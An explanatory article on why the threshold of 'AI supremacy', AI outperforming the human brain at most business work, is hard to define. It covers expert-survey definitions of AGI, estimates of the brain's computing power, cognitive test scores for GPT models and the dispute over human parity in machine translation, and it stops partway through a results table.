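# AI supremacy in business: why it is hard to say when AI outperforms the human brain at most work

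## What the threshold says and what it leaves unspecified

AI supremacy is one name for the point at which artificial intelligence (AI) outperforms the human brain in most business applications, though the phrase more often refers to the lead that one country or company holds over its rivals in building AI. The first meaning has no recognised author. It resembles several better-known definitions, from company documents and surveys of AI researchers, that mark a future date by comparing machines with people across a wide range of paid work. Some of these concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. There is no agreed test for AGI.

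Two well-informed people could read the definition in October 2026, with the same test results in front of them, and disagree about whether AI has met it. A software executive might compare the strongest commercial model, equipped with search and a code editor, with an ordinary office employee doing screen work, and conclude that AI has crossed the threshold. A labour economist might include warehouse shifts, site visits and sales calls, compare AI with someone ten years into the job, and require it to run for a month without a supervisor. He might conclude that the threshold is a long way off. Both could have their facts right and still interpret the definition differently. Even the term "business applications" is ambiguous, since it means programs such as payroll systems in the software trade and any use of intelligence in a business in ordinary English.

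By 2024, there was a similar disagreement about AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, some prominent computer scientists argued that language models had already achieved it, while the psychologist Alison Gopnik called AGI "a very good marketing slogan". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that year, "You and I will probably not agree on the month or even the year."

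Anyone who wants to settle the matter for AI supremacy has to make at least these choices:

- which AI system counts: a single model, or whichever specialised program does best at each job, and with what tools and how much human help
- which human it competes with: an average adult, a typical worker in the trade, a leading expert, a team
- what "outperforms" measures (quality, speed, cost, frequency of serious mistakes) and by what margin
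- which tasks are on the list, and whether physical work is among them
- what share of the list amounts to "most", and how to count it
- who judges

### One formula for the open choices

A single sum can hold all of these choices:

S(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ · bᵢ(t)

The letter i stands for a task on the list. The term bᵢ(t) equals 1 if AI at time t beats the human comparator on task i, and 0 otherwise. The weight wᵢ is how much task i counts in the total, and the weights add up to 1. S(t) is therefore the share of business work, from 0 to 1, on which AI is ahead at time t. AI reaches the threshold at the first date when S(t) exceeds some chosen share q. If "most" means a bare majority, q is 0.5.

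An invented example shows how much S depends on how tasks are weighted and which worker the AI is compared with. Staff at an insurance office spend 10% of their hours drafting letters, 15% checking claims against policies, 15% updating records, 25% negotiating settlements and 35% inspecting damaged property. AI beats the typical employee at the first three. If every task counts equally, S is 3 out of 5, or 0.6, and AI has passed the halfway mark. If tasks count by hours, S is 0.4 and it has not. If the same AI is instead compared with the office's best claims checker and loses to her at checking claims, the equal-weight S also drops to 0.4.

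Most of the difficulty is in bᵢ(t), because someone must choose the system, the comparator, the measure and the judge before assigning any task a 1 or 0. The term is also binary, so an AI that did every task 95% as well as the comparator would score zero, though a business might find it extremely useful at a tenth of the price. An AI that was slightly better than the comparator on 51% of the work would cross the threshold, even if it were hopeless at the rest.

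A deeper objection is that the list of tasks may change. In the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, Ernest Davis argues that AI often transforms a process instead of taking over the steps a person used to perform. A comparison with human performance may then not predict how useful the system is or whether it replaces anyone. If routing software makes a dispatcher's phone calls unnecessary, it hasn't outperformed the dispatcher at making calls, so it is unclear what value to enter in the formula for that task. The formula can't solve this problem, but applying it can at least require users to specify whether the list consists of the tasks people do today or those left after businesses have reorganised.

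### Nilsson's employment test

The idea of judging machines by the jobs they can do is as old as the computer. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a public timeline that invites corrections, begins with a 1947 lecture by Alan Turing. He said that the ACE, a computer he was designing, could do any job of a "human computer", a person employed to calculate, in one ten-thousandth of the time. His claim specified both an occupation and a margin. Later definitions are broader and mostly vaguer.

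In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed the employment test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. In the passage reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, AI programs pass if they can perform "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and researchers can measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. That fraction is S(t) with every job weighted equally. Nilsson's bar for each job is lower than the one in AI supremacy, because "acceptably" does not require the machine to be better than anyone.

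*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, points out that Nilsson also changed his test. He first asked for programs that perform people's jobs, and later only for the potential to automate economically important jobs completely, whether or not anyone had done so. The change makes sense because a union contract or a licensing law can preserve a job that a machine could do, so a count of vanished jobs would not measure machine ability alone.

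Nilsson also wrote, in a line the economist Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes, that real human-level AI would imply that most paid tasks could be automated. This is close to the wording of AI supremacy. Automating most paid tasks would not imply human-level AI, however, because a large enough collection of narrow programs might do it without anything resembling a general mind. Nilsson favoured general-purpose systems that could learn a job as a person does, but "AI outperforms" could describe either kind of system.

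### How later definitions fill the gaps

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom explain that when they polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013, they avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provoked resistance. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human. One expert replied that he or she could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also conceded that they might have done better to specify "most", and to say whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. If every profession counts equally, a country's few piano tuners count as much as all of its shop assistants, but if professions are weighted by how many people work in them, the piano tuners hardly count.

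AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, adopted the term for its own surveys. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the question as much like Müller and Bostrom's, with a refined definition, but the change was drastic, because HLMI now required machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task. This settles the required share by setting S(t) to 1, and the weights no longer matter, since any task with a positive weight can block the result. However, a single task can then delay the threshold indefinitely. Perhaps for that reason, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, tell respondents to ignore aspects of a task where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. They also tell respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

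In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) asked when machines would "collectively" be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do each one. "Collectively" means that no single system has to do every task. In principle, one could find the median paid worker for a task, but not a typical human. For plumbing, the comparison is with the median paid plumber rather than with someone who has never done the work.

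OpenAI's Charter, first published in 2018, defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". This is the closest of the four definitions to AI supremacy.

| Definition | Wording | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Systems must be highly autonomous; work must have economic value | Which humans; what "outperform" measures; the task list; "most"; the judge |
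| HLMI, Müller and Bostrom | "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Unit is the profession; equal performance is enough | "Typical"; "most"; speed and cost; the judge |
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | No human help; quality and cost together; share is 100%; feasibility, not use | Which workers; limits of "every task"; the judge |
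| Human-level machine intelligence, Zhang and colleagues | over 90% of economically relevant tasks, "better than the median human paid to do that task" | Machines count together; comparator; share | The task list; how to count the 90%; cost; the judge |

In the table, Müller and Bostrom's definition accepts a tie, while the other three require the machine to win. A system exactly level with the typical human in every profession would therefore satisfy Müller and Bostrom's definition but score zero on a formula that counts only wins. AI supremacy uses the word "outperforms", so it belongs with the stricter group.

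Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, observe that OpenAI's wording leaves unclear which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Their own report, published by the research organisation RAND, uses two different definitions of HLMI, describing it in one place as beating humans at every task and in another as doing most professions as well as a typical human. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the researchers checked it.) OpenAI has not clarified its wording since. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the mission of making AGI benefit humanity but does not define AGI.

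None of the four specifies who should judge, and more careful schemes have not closed the other gaps. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a ladder of AGI levels from "emerging" to "superhuman". As Scientific American noted, they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human benchmarks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told the magazine that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer connected to the internet, which excludes physical work such as loading trucks.

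### The contrast with quantum supremacy

The word "supremacy" already has a technical use in physics. The physicist John Preskill coined "quantum supremacy" in 2012, and in Quanta Magazine's *Why I Called It ‘Quantum Supremacy’* (2019) he explained it as the point where quantum computers can do things that classical computers can't, useful or not. One task is enough, so in the formula's terms, quantum supremacy requires only a single bᵢ equal to 1, with no weights or share.

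Google claimed the milestone in 2019 with a device of 53 qubits, the quantum counterparts of a computer's bits. The device ran a random sequence of instructions and then measured the qubits to produce a string of output bits. Google reported that this took minutes and would take the strongest supercomputers thousands of years. Preskill acknowledged that the team had picked the problem to show off the machine and that the problem otherwise had little practical interest.

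The Los Angeles Times' *Google claims ‘quantum supremacy’* (2019) reported that IBM's scientists disputed the claim, saying their Summit supercomputer could do the same job in two and a half days, not the 10,000 years Google had stated. The dispute was over how fast a classical computer could do the task. Aaronson (2019), in *Quantum Dominance, Hegemony, and Superiority*, describes the standard for comparison as the fastest classical supercomputers running the fastest known algorithms, a standard that rises whenever someone finds a better algorithm. Experts therefore disagreed about whether Google had achieved supremacy even on a single contrived task judged by speed. AI supremacy needs a comparable verdict on each of a great many tasks, most of which can't be settled by timing, and then an agreed way to combine the verdicts.

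If AI had to outperform people at only one task, it would have met the threshold by 1997, when Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. But people didn't take that win to mean that computers had overtaken them at business.

Preskill preferred "supremacy" to "advantage" because a horse that wins by a nose has an advantage, whereas he had in mind a machine that was vastly faster. The definition of AI supremacy uses the stronger word, but AI "outperforms" the human brain even if it does so by a narrow margin.

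### Why forecasters want a threshold

Forecasters need a specific event to date, because a prediction like "AI will keep improving" can't be scored against what happens. Surveys taken years apart are comparable only if their questions cover the same event, so Müller and Bostrom kept their questions close to those of earlier polls. The event's consequences also matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts survey, justified its definition on the ground that society would change profoundly if machines could do all tasks more cost-effectively than human workers.

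People also want a threshold to act on. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to tie plans to observable triggers, such as AI finishing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. The software trigger is far easier to check than AI supremacy, but the research trigger still requires deciding how to measure half of the work.

OpenAI's Charter attaches a promise to its definition of AGI. If a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Someone would have to estimate that chance even though OpenAI has never published which tasks count or which humans the AI would be compared with. Lawmakers have the same difficulty. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple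 University, told Scientific American that writing a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". Sarma and colleagues report that in policy exercises RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

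## Measuring AI against the human brain

In June 2025 the New York Times reported that Meta was preparing to unveil a laboratory devoted to "superintelligence". Slashdot's *Meta Is Creating a New AI Lab To Pursue 'Superintelligence'* repeats the newspaper's definition of the word as "a hypothetical A.I. system that exceeds the powers of the human brain". Abraham's *Meta creates secret 'superintelligence' lab to pursue beyond-human AI* instead describes the goal as surpassing human cognitive capabilities "across all domains". Fortune (2025) noted that superintelligence has no agreed formal definition but typically means vastly surpassing people in "virtually all domains". A pocket calculator multiplies better than the brain, so on a generous reading it meets the Times's definition, though it doesn't meet the other two.

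The neuroscientist Dean Burnett (2025), in *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, shortened the Times's wording to "more powerful than the human brain" and called the claim "functionally meaningless". In physics, power is the rate at which something uses energy, measured in watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts and a large language model needs far more, so any working AI program is already more powerful than the brain. Figures for current hardware support his point. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that run AI, specifies a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips. That comes to 2,500 watts per chip, or 125 times what the brain uses. By this measure, a chip would also count as more powerful if it wasted more electricity.

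Burnett grants that Meta presumably meant something else, such as an AI that is smarter or can do more things. He thinks this is no better, because measuring human intelligence is already uncertain. He probably goes too far. Watts are a silly measure of a mind, but they are definite enough that a claim about them can be false. Researchers have proposed more sensible measures, such as estimating the brain's speed as if it were a computer, or giving AI the kinds of tests that psychologists give people.

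### Processing power

The usual unit of computing speed in this debate is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. An operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Chip makers publish this figure for their products, but researchers have to infer it for the brain.

One early method starts with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, credits the human retina with a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. A vision program needs roughly 100 computer instructions for each detection, so the speed needed to match the retina is:

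100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 10¹⁴, or a hundred trillion, instructions per second for the whole brain. In another work, *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

Both steps of the calculation are shaky. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the 1980s he scaled up from the same retina figure by counting neurons, which gave 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold. His first estimate, in the 1970s, compared switching operations in brains and circuits and gave 10¹².

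Moravec's retina figure may be much too low. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, objects that the retina does far more than detect edges and motion. It can also anticipate movement, signal that an expected stimulus is missing and adapt to different lighting. Judging by recent neural networks that predict its output, the retina alone may need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. But Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers and suspects that the networks do much more arithmetic than the job requires.

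Moravec assumed efficient programs that would imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons at a time. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) instead examine a proposal to scan a particular brain and build software that reproduces its internal workings closely enough to behave as the original would. The computing power needed depends on how much detail the software must include. They assume that at some scale between atoms and the whole brain, finer detail stops affecting behaviour. They did not know where that scale lies, or for certain that it exists, so they estimated the computing power needed for each level of detail separately. The dates in their table are the earliest years in which $1 million would buy enough processing power, according to two trends in computer prices.

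| What the model tracks | FLOP/s needed | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 | 2023 |
| Firing of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels as well | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |
| Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

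The first row assumes 10¹³ connections between groups of neurons, each needing one operation, updated 100 times a second. The last assumes 10²⁵ molecules, each needing 1,000 operations, updated 10¹⁵ times a second. An informal poll of invited experts at a 2007 workshop in Oxford pointed to the three middle rows, which still differ by a factor of ten million. Researchers now have much better tools for recording and mapping brains, but Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), reviewing progress since the roadmap, still describe emulation as matching a brain "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* found published estimates of the brain's computing needs from 10¹² to 10²⁸, and warned that some did not look credible.

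Carlsmith, a philosopher who consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy, asked the narrower question of what computing speed would be enough to perform any mental task the brain can, whether or not the computer works like a brain. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is steel. An engineer can estimate how many bricks would be enough to replace the steel, but can't tell from that estimate the smallest number that could span the river. Asking how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge makes even less sense until someone defines equivalence.

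He relies most on an estimate based on the brain's signalling. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other. Each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 operations to model the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He argues that this range plausibly covers learning too, and that the brain's other forms of signalling are too slow, imprecise or rare to add much.

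Two cross-checks gave him some reassurance. First, he compared an image-recognition network with the visual cortex and scaled up to the whole brain. This gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, although he described some of the inputs as "very made-up". Second, he considered the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing information. Within that limit, an idealised computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform roughly 10²¹ ordinary operations a second, and several experts were confident that the brain performs fewer. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10%.

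A current chip shows how little such a range can decide. NVIDIA rates one Rubin chip at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Dividing that speed by each of Carlsmith's figures gives a number of brains per chip:

- at the low figure, 10¹³, one chip equals 400 brains
- at the central figure, 10¹⁵, it equals 4 brains
- at the high figure, 10¹⁷, it equals 0.04 of a brain, so matching one brain takes 25 chips

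Whether the chip rates above the brain depends on which estimate is used from the range Carlsmith finds plausible, and on the number format. With more precise 32-bit numbers, the chip's rating drops to 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is below the central figure as well as the high one. With less precise 4-bit numbers, it rises to 3.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or 35 brains at the central figure. A full rack of 72 chips running at 16 bits exceeds even the high figure, by which it equals nearly three brains. If the brain's abilities turned out to require 10²¹ FLOP/s, even NVIDIA's data centre with 40,000 chips would supply less than a sixth of one brain.

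Carlsmith would not conclude from any of these results that the chip can or cannot match the human brain. His full study, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain* (2020), warns that nobody can tell from his estimates alone which real computers could match human performance. A computer also needs enough memory and fast enough data transfer to keep its arithmetic units busy.

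A computer also needs the right software to match the brain at work, and hardware comparisons don't measure software. A Rubin chip has the same FLOP/s rating whether it is running a language model or forecasting the weather. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in 2020, more than Carlsmith's high figure for the brain. If processing power settled the question, a business could have declared AI supremacy that year without checking whether Fugaku could answer a customer's letter.

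Forecasters who use brain estimates can fairly reply that they never treated matching the brain's hardware as sufficient. Carlsmith notes that Moravec himself recognised the software problem. Carlsmith also describes how Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy, combined brain estimates with other assumptions in her work on "biological anchors" to estimate when it would be feasible to train various kinds of AI system. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, she considered several hypotheses about the relevant scale of computing and gave probabilities for a range of dates.

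Training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. One image-recognition network mentioned in Carlsmith's study took about 10¹⁹ operations to train, a billion times the 10¹⁰ or so it needs to classify a picture. The Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero trained on about 5 million games. Training also turns computing and data into software that nobody knew how to write by hand. An estimate of the computing needed for training therefore includes at least part of the work of creating the software, which a comparison of running speeds leaves out.

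This reply seems right but incomplete. Cotra's method uses the brain figure to help estimate when a separately defined event will happen, so an error in the figure changes the date but not the definition. The change could be large. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that needing ten times as much computing would add about five years to their own dates, and at that rate the gap between Carlsmith's low and high figures amounts to 20 years. But someone still has to define what the trained system must be able to do, and Carlsmith calls the link between kinds of training and the resulting abilities a "knotty question".

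### Mental ability

Psychologists have spent more than a century testing what human minds can do, and some AI researchers now borrow their methods. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To turn this into a test, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts human abilities into broad and narrow ones based on which test results tend to correlate. Many standard intelligence tests for individuals now follow this theory.

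Their scheme has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total and divided into narrower skills with sample tasks. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes working out an unstated rule from feedback on a few attempts. Long-term memory storage includes retelling the gist of a story after a delay and sticking to a user's corrections without a reminder. An AI that solved everything would score 100%, which they call AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

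| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

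GPT-5 is more than a year old, so its total doesn't show what the best models of October 2026 would score. The table is more useful as a test of the scoring method.

A total score can hide a disabling gap. Since each ability is worth 10%, an AI could score 90% while being unable to store new information. A person with that gap could hardly hold a job, because a manager would have to explain every morning who the clients were and what they had agreed to the day before. If the total were the lowest of the ten results instead of their sum, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide the large improvement between them. Hendrycks and colleagues publish the separate results, describe the profile as "jagged" and identify memory storage as a critical weakness. Their definition of AGI also avoids the problem, because an AI with any gap scores below 100%. But a partial total can mislead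 when quoted by itself, and claims that AI outperforms people at "most" work encourage people to quote it that way. GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean that it outperforms the human brain at more than half of all abilities or tasks.

The scale can't show AI outperforming people either. The score for each ability is capped at 10%, so a model that does mathematics far better than a well-educated adult scores no higher than one that just solves the tasks. According to the paper, current AIs are much smarter than people on some specific tasks, but the total score doesn't reflect this.

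The authors also chose to weight the abilities equally, to reward breadth. GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points available for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 8 of the 30 for working memory and the two kinds of long-term memory. An employer who needed a model to draft textbook questions would have good reason to weight the abilities differently from one who needed it to look after a client for a year.

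Whether a gap in ability is disabling also depends on what the AI has to work with. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities partly so that a system can't use one strength to make up for the lack of another. That makes sense for a study of minds, but businesses routinely rely on such workarounds. A model that stores nothing might still look after a client adequately if it could search the client's file, just as a forgetful salesman gets by with a notebook. The file won't help if nobody wrote down the important detail. So the zero for memory may overstate a model's weakness in some offices but not in others.

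Google DeepMind published its own cognitive taxonomy in March 2026. Such a taxonomy can make comparisons with human minds more specific, but its users still have to choose the tasks for each category and decide how much each failure matters.

### The dispute over whether human intelligence is general

Scoring AI against a human profile assumes that profile is the right target. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), co-written by neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, rejects that assumption. It argues that people are specialists who are good at tasks that mattered for survival, and that they feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

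Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history. He is weak compared with a modern chess program, which isn't especially hard to write. He looks brilliant because other people are so bad at chess. Walking across a room feels easy to people but is difficult for machines, a pattern researchers call Moravec's paradox, after the same Moravec who measured the retina. Other animals have abilities that people lack, such as finding their way by echo. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human intelligence general is defining "general" as the range of things that humans do.

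Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had answered an earlier version of this argument, and Elon Musk took his side. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis objected to treating general intelligence as the same thing as universal intelligence. Universal intelligence would be the ability to act well in every environment a computer could represent, which nobody claims people have. General intelligence is the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and Hassabis said brains are "extremely general" by that standard.

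The authors answer that people have neither kind. Even if a brain could in principle compute anything, which the authors don't think is obvious, real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis and his critics are partly discussing different things, since he describes what a brain could learn without practical limits and they describe what people manage within them. The critics' version suits a claim about business better, because a firm that needs its accounts by Friday gains nothing from an employee who could master accountancy given unlimited time. But their chess example is less damaging in business than in theory. A company choosing someone to negotiate a lease needs to know whether that person will do better than the alternatives, not whether humans are objectively good at negotiating.

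Goldfeder and colleagues also review popular definitions of AGI and find a fault in each. They reject the standard used by Hendrycks's group, a well-educated adult, because human cognition isn't general and is too narrow a goal. OpenAI's phrase about outperforming people at most economically valuable work appears in their table twice. In one row they fault it for covering only work of economic worth, which they say is clearly not general. In the other they call it "Not Assessable", because any evaluation would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks. Only the second objection applies to AI supremacy, which doesn't require generality. New business applications keep appearing, so a list of tasks drawn up this year will be incomplete the next.

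Their own proposal is superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can also fill gaps in what humans can do. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. Learning speed is worth measuring, and employers value it in people. But someone must still choose the new tasks, and "important" is no easier to define than "economically valuable". The proposal does draw attention to work that comparisons with the brain leave out. If a bank uses AI to read every transaction within a second, there may be no human performance to compare it with, because no bank has had enough clerks to do this.

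### Why a match with the brain leaves the business claim open

A perfect emulation of a concert pianist's brain would equal a human brain in any unit of measurement, but on its first day in an insurance office it would probably be no better at settling claims than the pianist.

Sandberg and Bostrom list separate criteria for a successful brain emulation. One is that its activity resembles that of one particular brain more than any other. Another is that it can fill a social role, for instance by performing all the tasks of some normally human job. They note that this job criterion involves social and economic considerations. They leave it aside, along with two others on the mind and personal identity, calling all three "poorly-understood and hard to operationalize". AI supremacy is a claim about the job criterion, which a finished emulation might meet in one occupation and fail in another.

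A collection of narrow programs could reach AI supremacy or pass Nilsson's employment test even if each program lacked most of Hendrycks's ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues state that they measure "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", that their score does not directly predict automation, and that they leave out physical abilities such as motor skills. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson is a co-author, so these limits are probably deliberate.

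Comparing AI with the brain also leaves out price, which matters to a business. Moravec thought in 1998 that the fastest supercomputers were close to human brainpower, but he doubted that anyone would use them to imitate a person. He asked why an owner would tie up a $20 million machine to develop one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available.

Employers can observe only the work their employees produce, which depends on training, tools and colleagues as well as the brain, and which varies from day to day. A test of the claim that AI outperforms the human brain in most business applications therefore has to compare AI with the measured performance of particular people on particular tasks.

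## Which people and which AI system are compared

The same translation program could easily outperform an average adult, match a typical paid translator and do worse than a specialist or an agency. Suppose a machinery importer needs a contract with a Chinese supplier translated into English. An average British or American adult can't read Chinese, so almost any program would do better. A typical paid translator would produce a usable text. A translator who specialises in commercial law might also notice that one clause makes the buyer pay for late delivery, and an agency would have a second translator check the first one's work.

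For most business tasks, the typical paid worker is probably the most useful comparison, since that is roughly whom a firm would otherwise hire. Zhang and colleagues used a similar comparison in their survey. But a firm facing a lawsuit that could bankrupt it wants a leading lawyer, and won't care that a program beats the median one.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human" is not a well-defined standard at all, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has fixed the resources they should have. He concludes that "human-level intelligence" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as a theoretical definition. That matters less in business, where an employer wants precisely a sociological comparison: how does this program do against the people we could hire? His notation is useful, though. He writes performance as Π(τ, A; B), where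 τ is the task, A is the agent and B is its budget of computing, memory, practice examples, time and tools. If people get a budget too, the term for task i in the formula for AI supremacy becomes:

bᵢ(t) = 1 if Π(i, M; Bₘ) > Π(i, H; Bₕ), and 0 otherwise

Here M is the AI system at time t, and H is the person. Changing either budget can change the result, even if the system and the person stay the same.

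A translator with a week will catch mistakes she would miss in an afternoon. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* that translators have limited time, attention and motivation, and generally do better when they can check their work or their reputation depends on it.

It is harder to decide which tools people may use in the comparison, because ordinary tools now include AI. Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, observed that crowd workers hired to translate often used an online translator, sometimes without correcting its output. A "human" score based on such work partly measures the translator. Researchers can ban AI from the test, but then they measure people under conditions that many offices no longer have. If they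 allow it, a system working alone has to beat a person who can consult a similar system.

### What a human baseline has to include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. Its requirements for human baselines would apply just as well to bookkeeping. A developer who compares a model with people should report:

- how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developer recruited them
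- how well they did, with a reason if the summary figure is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's
- the conditions of their test, including what resources they could use
- any differences between their test and the model's

A developer with no human baseline should explain why a comparison would be inappropriate or unfeasible, and offer some other reference point.

It is easy to overlook the rule that people and AI should be compared using the same summary figure, such as the average or the best result. Suppose ten bookkeepers look for 20 planted errors in a set of accounts. On average they find 12, and the best finds 18. A model tries ten times and finds 11 on average and 17 on its best attempt. Someone who compares the model's best attempt with the average bookkeeper will report a clear win for AI, even though the bookkeepers have both the higher average and the higher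 best score.

Developers have not reported such details reliably. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with the standard. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but they were inconsistent about many others, and a few details appeared in none of the reports. The comparison covers test reporting in general, so it doesn't show how good the human baselines were.

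Even a fully disclosed comparison is unfair if the people or the test material were unsuitable. But disclosure lets other researchers discover such problems, as they did with Microsoft's translation system.

### The dispute over machine translation

In March 2018 Hassan's team at Microsoft announced that their system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores people gave to the system's translations and to human ones. They tested the system on 2,001 sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one sentence at a time and rated how accurately each translation conveyed the Chinese, on a scale from 0 to 100.

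The machine averaged 69.0 and professional translators, whom Microsoft had told to work from scratch, averaged 68.5, a difference too small to be significant. Hassan and colleagues also compared the machine with translations that people had made by correcting Google Translate's output, which averaged 67.3, and with WMT's own human translations, which were known to contain errors and averaged 62.1. The machine significantly outperformed both. To its credit, Microsoft based its headline claim on the strongest of the three human baselines. Within this one study, then, AI either tied with people or beat them, depending on which human translations it was compared with.

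The study was careful in other ways. The researchers planted damaged translations to catch inattentive raters, repeated the test on several samples, and published their data. They also said that parity didn't mean the system outperformed people or made no errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or subjects.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the same machine and professional translations. They used only articles originally written in Chinese, and hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience as raters. Raters saw the two translations side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Four judged which translation better expressed the meaning of the Chinese, and four others judged which was better English without seeing the Chinese. Both groups rated single sentences in random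 order as well as whole articles.

| What raters judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |
| Quality of English, single sentences | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% |
| Quality of English, whole articles | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% |

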